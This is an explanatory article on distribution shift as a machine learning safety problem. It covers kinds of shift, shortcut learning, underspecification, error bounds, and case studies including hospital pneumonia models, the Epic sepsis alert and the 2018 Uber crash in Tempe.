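# Distribution Shift as a Safety Problem in Machine Learning

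## What is distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine learning system's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean studio recordings may have to transcribe a phone call from a busy street, or a diagnostic model trained at one hospital may be used at another where the patients are older. Whether what the system learned in training is still good enough depends on how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

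Statisticians have studied one form of distribution shift, a change in how common each category is, since at least 1966 (Tasche, 2023, *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*). In AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed distribution shift as one of five research problems about accidents, and called for systems that often perform well on a new distribution and can detect when they are performing badly.

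### Learning from examples

Most of the theory concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Each example pairs an input x (a photograph, a list of symptoms, an email) with a label y (cat or dog, the diagnosis, spam or not spam). The model is a function f that takes x and returns a prediction f(x), and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. A loss function scores the prediction against the label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

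Now suppose that the world supplies examples according to some probability distribution P(x, y), which gives a probability to every combination of input and label. The risk of a model is its average loss over that whole distribution:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the error rate, so a risk of 0.075 means an accuracy of 92.5%. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. What developers have is n examples, and on these they can compute the empirical risk:

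R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means adjusting the parameters until this number is small. It is what ordinary training does.

Estimating real risk from empirical risk relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next. "Identically distributed" means that all examples come from the same P, including those the model will process in use. If this holds, a test set that the developers kept out of training works like a well-run opinion poll. If the model classifies 92.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point either way.

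*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the assumption a contract, and one that deployment often breaks. Amodei and colleagues had used the same word ten years earlier. They complained of an "extremely brittle implicit contract" under which most systems only necessarily work if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that they thought hard to check and rare in practice. One can write down what a breach costs:

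deployment risk = empirical risk + (training-distribution risk − empirical risk) + (deployment risk − training-distribution risk)

More training examples shrink the gap between empirical risk and risk on the training distribution, which is the gap classical learning theory studies. Distribution shift adds a second gap, between risk on the training distribution and risk in deployment, and more training examples may not shrink it.

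### What can change

In symbols, distribution shift is simply

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

This covers any difference at all, so it isn't much use until one asks which part of the distribution has changed. Probability theory allows two ways of taking a joint distribution apart:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input, which is the rule the model should learn. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given the answer. The standard kinds of shift occur when one factor changes while the other factor in its pair stays fixed. The table lists them in much the same way as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) does.

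| Kind of shift | In training | In deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P_train(x) P(y \| x) | P_deploy(x) P(y \| x) | Photographs of cats and dogs in training, cartoons in use |
| Label shift | P_train(y) P(x \| y) | P_deploy(y) P(x \| y) | A disease becomes rarer but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | P(x) P_train(y \| x) | P(x) P_deploy(y \| x) | Doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis |
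| Subpopulation shift | Σ α_k P_k(x, y) | Σ β_k P_k(x, y) | The same kinds of road scene, but more of them at night |

In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution P_k, and only the proportions of the groups change, from α_k in training to β_k in use. A shift to a new domain is the limiting case, where a group with zero weight in training appears in use. The training data then provide no direct evidence of how the model will behave on that group, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that even perfect behaviour on every input that could occur in training need not constrain behaviour elsewhere. Importance weighting, a correction that counts some training examples more heavily than others, has no examples from the new group to reweight.

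*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a rule of thumb for choosing between the two assumptions. Covariate shift is the natural choice when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. The chapter also describes a covariate shift that its authors encountered at a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Samples were harder to get from healthy older men than from sick patients, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy comparison group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption, and these differences would not separate the sick from the healthy among real patients. According to the chapter, conventional methods probably could not have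 corrected the data, and the company lost a good deal of money.

The terminology for distribution shift is inconsistent, so the formulas are a safer guide than the names. Tasche lists "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift" as other names for label shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) defines "individual selection bias" with exactly the formula for covariate shift. The same name can also refer to different shifts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives "conditional shift" as a synonym for concept shift, a change in P(y | x), whereas *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) reserves it for a change in P(x | y). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds "semantic shift" for changes over time in the distribution of labels,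 and lists label shift separately.

### Three small cases

Take an image classifier for road scenes that is right on 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images. Its developers train and test it on a mix of 90% day and 10% night:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.5%

A delivery company then installs it in vans that work mostly after dark, so that the mix becomes 40% day and 60% night:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%

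The error rate has risen from 7.5% to 20%, although the model, the correct label for each image and the difficulty of night images have not changed. This is subpopulation shift, and it is also covariate shift because the labelling rule is the same. The test results already included the model's errors on night images, but those images made up only one-tenth of the test set.

The same arithmetic also shows that a shift is not always harmful. If the classifier is used in school buses, where 99% of the driving is by day, its accuracy rises to 94.75%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish failure, and that no general rule relates the size of the difference to the size of the danger. They also warn that a change in rare but consequential cases may matter even if the average stays steady.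 In the school buses, average accuracy would improve, but the classifier would still be wrong on 30% of night images.

Theory also explains why some shifts are harmless. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same, so a model that had learned it correctly for every input would not need correcting when the distribution of inputs changed. Amodei and colleagues discuss this possibility but note that real models often only approximate P(y | x). An approximation that fits well where the training data were dense can be poor where they were sparse.

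The medical case is an example of label shift. Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). In a specialist clinic, 10% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. The other 900 are healthy, and 90 of them also test positive. A positive result is therefore right 50% of the time.

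If the test is then used to screen 1,000 people from the general population, where 1% have the disease, 10 will be ill and 9 of them will test positive, but so will 99 of the 990 healthy people. A positive result is now right in 9 of 108 cases, or about 8%.

The test itself has not changed. P(x | y), the chance of each result given the person's true condition, is the same in both places. But P(y | x), the chance that someone with a positive result is ill, has fallen by a factor of six. Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this drop.

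CLINC is a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are outside what the assistant can handle. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies systems that answer only when a check approves the answer, reports that 18.18% of CLINC's official test requests are out of scope, compared with 6.25% in the pool it used for evaluation. When out-of-scope requests reached 30%, the precision of an unadjusted system (the share of its accepted answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Correcting exactly for the new proportions brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

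The third case is concept shift, where the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose doctors diagnose a condition when a patient scores 10 or more on a questionnaire, and a model applies this rule perfectly. A professional body then lowers the threshold to 8. If one patient in ten scores 8 or 9, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, even though the patients and their scores have not changed. All its mistakes are missed diagnoses. The correct answer can also vary by place. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States.

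*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, since nothing can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. The experiments in *Available Guardrails* fit that judgement. If P(x) has not changed, comparing old and new inputs does not show what to correct. Under a mild shift (5% on the paper's severity scale), recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of requests that the system answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered none. The textbook chapter says that shifts this sudden are rare in practice, and that the task usually changes slowly enough for developers to update the model with new data.

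### Why unlabelled inputs cannot settle the matter

Once a system is in use, its operators have plenty of inputs but few correct answers to check its outputs against. A hospital has every scan immediately but may wait years to learn which patients had cancer. It would therefore be convenient to work out how well the model is doing from how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

Without further assumptions, one can't tell from inputs alone how a shift has affected a model's performance. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which, from tomorrow, all cats count as dogs and all dogs count as cats, while the pictures stay the same. A classifier that was perfect before the change is then wrong every time. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that if inputs look identical before and after a shift, a method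 that uses only inputs should report no change in performance, even though the true change can be arbitrarily bad.

The assumption of covariate shift can be wrong in ordinary circumstances without any sign of the error, even though it may seem a sensible default because nobody swaps cats and dogs. In the medical test example, the screening programme might record results but never learn who was really ill. Its staff would know that 18% of people tested positive in the specialist clinic and that 10.8% do so now, but they would still have to work out what the drop means.

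If they assume label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the prevalence p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.108. This gives p = 1%, so a positive result is correct about 8% of the time.

If they assume covariate shift instead, each result implies the same chance of illness as in the specialist clinic, 50% for a positive and about 1.2% for a negative. The estimated prevalence is then 0.108 × 50% + 0.892 × 1.2%, or about 6.5%.

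Both explanations fit the records. Tasche states the general result that labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs are not enough to tell the two assumptions apart. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) likewise concludes, by a different argument, that every method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data depends on some assumption about the shift and may be useless if a different assumption holds.

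Unlabelled data can sometimes contradict the label shift assumption. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the share of positive results has to lie between 10% and 90% whatever the prevalence, so if a programme saw 5% positives, something other than prevalence must have changed. Covariate shift allows any mix of the inputs that occurred in training, so no unlabelled collection of those inputs can contradict it. This is presumably why Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption "very strong" and "untestable". They regard its untestability as the worse property for safety because it could lead to silent failures.

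Real shifts may also combine covariate shift and label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) reports the criticism that either one alone is too narrow for common tasks, and studies a model that includes both. In this model, the ratio of the deployment probability to the training probability of a pair (x, y) is a product u(x) × v(y), with one factor for the input and one for the label. The model is more realistic but harder to use. Tasche finds that unlabelled data do not determine the two factors without extra constraints.

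Labels from deployment show which kind of shift has occurred. If the screening programme followed up the 108 people in every 1,000 who tested positive, it would find about 9 of them ill under label shift and about 54 under covariate shift.

### Inputs that someone chose to cause failure

The shifts described so far have causes unrelated to the model's weak points, such as nightfall, a disease becoming rarer, or a committee revising a definition. Shifts can also be hostile, when someone selects inputs because they cause the model to make errors.

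The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an ordinary input with a small alteration that makes a model misclassify it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the usual formal version. Given an input x with the label y, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with size at most ε

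Risk under natural shift is the average loss over P_deploy, whereas an attacker looks for inputs with the highest loss. A model with low average loss can still fail badly under attack, because an attacker can exploit an error too rare to affect the average. For example, the road-scene classifier is right on 70% of night images. An attacker who finds some of the other 30% and submits only those reduces its accuracy to zero without altering any image.

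*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, treats robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes as two branches of research, with separate tests. Success in one does not guarantee success in the other, and *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) found mixed evidence on whether the two conflict or can improve together. If the size limit ε allows only alterations too small for a person to notice, a defence against them is not guaranteed to work on images with fog or photographs taken from an unusual angle. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists such natural variation among the limitations of the approach.

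The two sometimes overlap. Spammers study which messages get through a filter and base new ones on them, so the gradual drift that the filter's developers see in their data is also an attack.

### Shift that a system causes

A system that acts, unlike a classifier that sorts photographs, influences which inputs it receives next. Its inputs are therefore not independent, so both parts of the i.i.d. assumption fail, not only the assumption of identical distribution.

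*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) is about programs that learn to act by copying an expert. One of its test cases is steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart. If the expert keeps to the middle of the track, the training data contain few views from the edge. When the program makes a small mistake and drifts outwards, it has little training data for what is now on the screen, so its next decision is worse and the errors compound. A program that errs on 1% of its decisions, independently each time, has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 decisions. After that error, the 1% rate may no longer apply, because it was measured on the expert's views of the track. The track itself doesn't change during any of this. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can alter the situations a system encounters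 even when the environment's underlying rules stay fixed.

Predictions can also have this effect if people act on them. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and applicants in trainers tend to default. The lender starts approving loans based on footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy, and the correlation the model relied on disappears.

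*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives this a formal treatment. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from putting that model into use. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], where the example z comes from D(θ)

The parameters affect the score both through the model's predictions and through the data used to evaluate them. Ordinary training ignores the second effect. The paper's other examples include traffic forecasts that change which roads people take, and crime forecasts that change where police patrol, which may deter crime. The usual response is to retrain whenever the data seem to have shifted, but each retrained model can shift them again. A lender would want an equilibrium, a model that is optimal for the distribution it produces.

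*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes predictions that make themselves inaccurate from self-fulfilling prophecies. The footwear rule is an example of the first kind. Predictions about loans can be the second kind. A lender that charges more interest to applicants its model rates as risky may push some of them into default, and its records will then seem to confirm the rating.

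While a deployed model changes the data, outside influences such as seasons, markets or new policies usually keep changing it too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines the distribution that the model induces, D(θ), with a distribution P_t that changes over time because of these outside influences, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets the relative strength of the two. If defaults rise in the months after a lender introduces a new model, the lender can't tell from the default rate alone whether the model or the economy is responsible.

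## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in use?

A good score on a held-out test set is evidence only of how the model performs on the training distribution. The model may rely on a feature that predicts the answer there but not elsewhere, or it may be one of many models that score equally well but behave differently outside that distribution. It may also encounter a situation where the training data doesn't determine the right answer.

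### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures well when they followed the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

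At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). All three give the same empirical risk, and empirical risk minimization compares models only by that number. So something other than the data, such as the design of the network, has to determine which rule is learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position rule.

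Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model can classify most pictures of cows by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. A model may also label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs in the same way doesn't remove the correlation, because most of the new cows will be on grass too.

In these examples the intended rule would have scored as well as the shortcut, but sometimes the shortcut scores better. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) discusses a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate possible model on the training distribution has to use them. If, for example, the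 lesion's appearance alone allows 85% accuracy and the ink allows 95%, ERM will favour the ink. In a clinic that uses the model before a doctor examines the patient, there is no ink, and a model that relies on ink alone will classify every lesion as harmless. Longer training or a larger model wouldn't help, since relying on the ink already minimises the training loss.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call cases like the ink marks structural failures and distinguish them from failures due to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of these models may have learned the right thing, but the procedure has no way to identify it.

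Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

The early data determine only this difference. Growth is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and about 4.5% in the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

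Neural networks have millions of parameters, which leaves far more room for such differences. The researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was a poor guide to its score on the altered images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two models gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on the standard test.

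Underspecification still leaves much of the loss in these figures unexplained. All 50 models lost roughly 56 points on pixelated images, and the differences between them were small by comparison. The experiment probably understates the effect of underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, because changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of models that fit the data. Still, choosing the best of the 50 would have gained a developer only a few points.

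The researchers also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, differing only in their random starting values. The versions' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. In genetics, the researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well on British participants in a health database. A predictor's performance on the British test set was only weakly related to its performance on participants outside that group (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both).

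### Situations the training data leave open

The epidemic example has a correct answer that more data would eventually reveal. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a case where the training data leave the correct answer open. A robot has learned to make coffee on a work surface that only ever held mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with its training.

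The argument holds however clever the learning method is. Two households could have identical records of coffee-making without vases, even if one has a precious vase and the other has a vase it is about to throw out. Any method that learns from those records alone will produce the same robot for both. That robot will fail the first household if it pushes the vase aside as an obstacle, and the second if it stops work to protect the vase. When the training data leave open which goal the system should pursue, researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation.

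Plaut accepts that including vases in the training data would solve the problem for vases, but argues that training can't cover every situation in advance, partly because new situations keep arising after training. A stronger objection is that a robot could learn from books and websites that people generally dislike having their vases broken. A system with such broad knowledge faces far fewer open questions than one that has only seen mugs. But this objection doesn't contradict the argument, because it relies on giving the robot more information, and general knowledge won't tell the robot whether this particular vase is rubbish.

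The argument shows that no learning method can be right in every situation that its data leave open, but not how often such situations occur or how many of them matter.

### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. They call the training distribution the source and the deployment distribution the target. For tasks with two possible answers, every model h in a given class of models satisfies

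target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

The source error is the share of mistakes on the training distribution, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The second term measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways this class of models can detect. Any two models from the class disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is half the divergence d. Measuring it requires no labels because it only compares the models' outputs with each other.

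The last term, λ, is the error of the best single model for both distributions together:

λ = the smallest value of [source error(h*) + target error(h*)] over all models h* in the class

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. First, h can be wrong on a target input only if h* is wrong there or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. Second, by the definition of d, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. Third, the two can disagree on a source input only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

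The stars and moons example illustrates the divergence term. A rule that classifies by shape is right in both settings, so λ is zero, and the position rule makes no errors on the source. The two rules agree on every training picture but disagree on about half of the pictures in which position is random. Half the divergence is therefore at least 0.5, so the bound allows the 50% error rate that the network showed.

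By contrast, if the cat and dog labels are swapped, the divergence is zero but λ is 1, because every model's error rates before and after the swap add up to 1.

Measuring λ requires target labels, because λ includes an error rate on the target. Developers who rely on the bound therefore have to assume that λ is small. Under covariate shift, λ is zero if some model in the class captures the labelling rule exactly.

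### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network trained at one hospital would work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

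| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays reaches an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but within either hospital it is only about as good as the network trained there alone. The high score comes largely from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score reaches an AUC of 0.861. Networks can easily learn to identify the hospital. One trained to do so was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient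 at the edge of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly a patient's source predicted pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both sources had the same rate, AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, AUC rose to 0.899 on the two sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because the researchers changed the correlation themselves and held the overall rate fixed.

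Shift explains much of the gap between test and use here, but some of the gap may come from the labels. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. A model could therefore lose accuracy at a new hospital because the definition of a positive case had changed. The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Indiana supplied only 39 positive cases, so its AUCs are imprecise. Two of the five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals showed no significant drop, and Indiana was the new hospital in both.

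The study also shows how loose the Ben-David bound can be. A network that recognises the hospital and a model that always gives the same answer disagree on almost every image from one hospital and almost none from the other. Half the divergence between NIH and Mount Sinai is therefore above 0.999, so the bound allows a model to be wrong on every image. Moving a network between the two hospitals actually reduced its AUC by less than 0.1.

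### A sepsis alarm and its successor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

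In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the alert threshold the hospital used, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would therefore catch 23 of about 70 sepsis cases, miss 47, and raise about 158 false alarms.

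Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the orders, like the ink around a skin lesion, reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. But this flaw doesn't depend on any shift, because a model that detects a doctor's suspicion can score well at the hospital where it was trained and still warn the doctor too late.

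But differences in definition do not explain all the variation in performance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used a single clinical definition at four US health systems, and the original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

They mainly studied Epic's second version, released in 2022, which each hospital system adapted to its own past patients before use. Across 227,091 hospital encounters, it outperformed the original at every site, but its AUC varied from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

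Not all of this variation should be attributed to distribution shift. Wong and colleagues suggest in the 2026 study that some hospitals have patients whose sepsis is harder to predict. Sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival, and the specialist centres had more cases that began during a stay. The new model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count available, so the researchers excluded them. Because every site had adapted the model, the study can't show how much local training helped. It may also overstate the model's accuracy, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis.

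### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, states that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

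The car had enough distance to stop. At about 45 mph, it covered roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² stops a car from that speed in about 30 metres once the brakes are fully applied. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains the delay. The system classified the woman as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and then a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and began predicting her path afresh. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. So for about four seconds the system predicted that she would stay out of the car's way, although her path led in front of it.

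Uber was worried about false alarms, so it designed the system to suppress planned braking for one second after detecting an emergency. If full braking could not prevent the collision, the system would only sound a warning and slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

Plaut lists the crash among real-world failures of generalisation. Few of the system's training examples may have shown people pushing bicycles across a road, which would explain the unstable classifications, but this is an inference because the timeline covers the system's outputs and not its training data. The better-documented faults are in rules that engineers wrote. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, although it could still have extrapolated her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Describing this as a mismatch between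 the conditions the engineers designed for and those the car met stretches the idea of distribution shift well beyond training data.

The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the human operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and supervision of operators, insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. After the crash, Uber made two changes that required no new training data. The software now used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed available while Uber's system was driving.

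## How is robustness to distribution shift tested?

Researchers test robustness by training a model on one distribution and scoring it on labelled examples from another. Different groups compare their models using benchmarks, which are public test sets with agreed scoring rules. Researchers build a benchmark either by altering examples whose labels they already know or by collecting and labelling new ones. Most image benchmarks are variations on ImageNet, whose usual test set contains 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes.

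### Artificial corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by using software to damage ImageNet's usual test photographs. The 15 types of corruption include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions, all with the same objects and labels as the original.

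Some corruptions are harder to deal with than others, so the score compares a model with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E_s,c is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error for that type is

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (AlexNet's E_1,c + … + AlexNet's E_5,c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE_c, and lower is better. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had an mCE of 76.7%.

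But ResNet-50 was also better on undamaged photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs before dividing. If, for illustration, the average error on damaged photographs were 62% for ResNet-50 and 80% for AlexNet, the ordinary ratio would be 62/80, or 77.5%. But damage would have raised ResNet-50's error by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so the relative ratio would be 38.1/36.5, or about 104%. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a relative score of 105.0% for ResNet-50, which means that damage raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's.

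The mCE gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, however common they are in practice, so it doesn't estimate a model's error rate on images from any particular camera. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the test, so scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability. Each test item is a short sequence of frames in which a photograph changes very slightly, and the score is how often the model's answer changes between frames. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between frames 15.6% of the time when the size of the picture changed gradually. A model that is consistently wrong would do well, so the score is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

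Recent models do much better on ImageNet-C than earlier ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that large vision models lost little accuracy even as the damage became more severe, and that the better models' scores had levelled off. One possible reason, discussed below, is that the models' training data included images with similar damage.

### Repeating the original data collection

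Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 by repeating the original collection of ImageNet's test photographs as closely as they could, without any deliberate change. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed each class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it was called its selection frequency. For each class, the researchers then drew ten pictures with roughly the same mix of selection frequencies as the original test set.

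Accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 points lower for most models. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 new photographs, sampling error is only about one point either way, which is too small to explain the drop.

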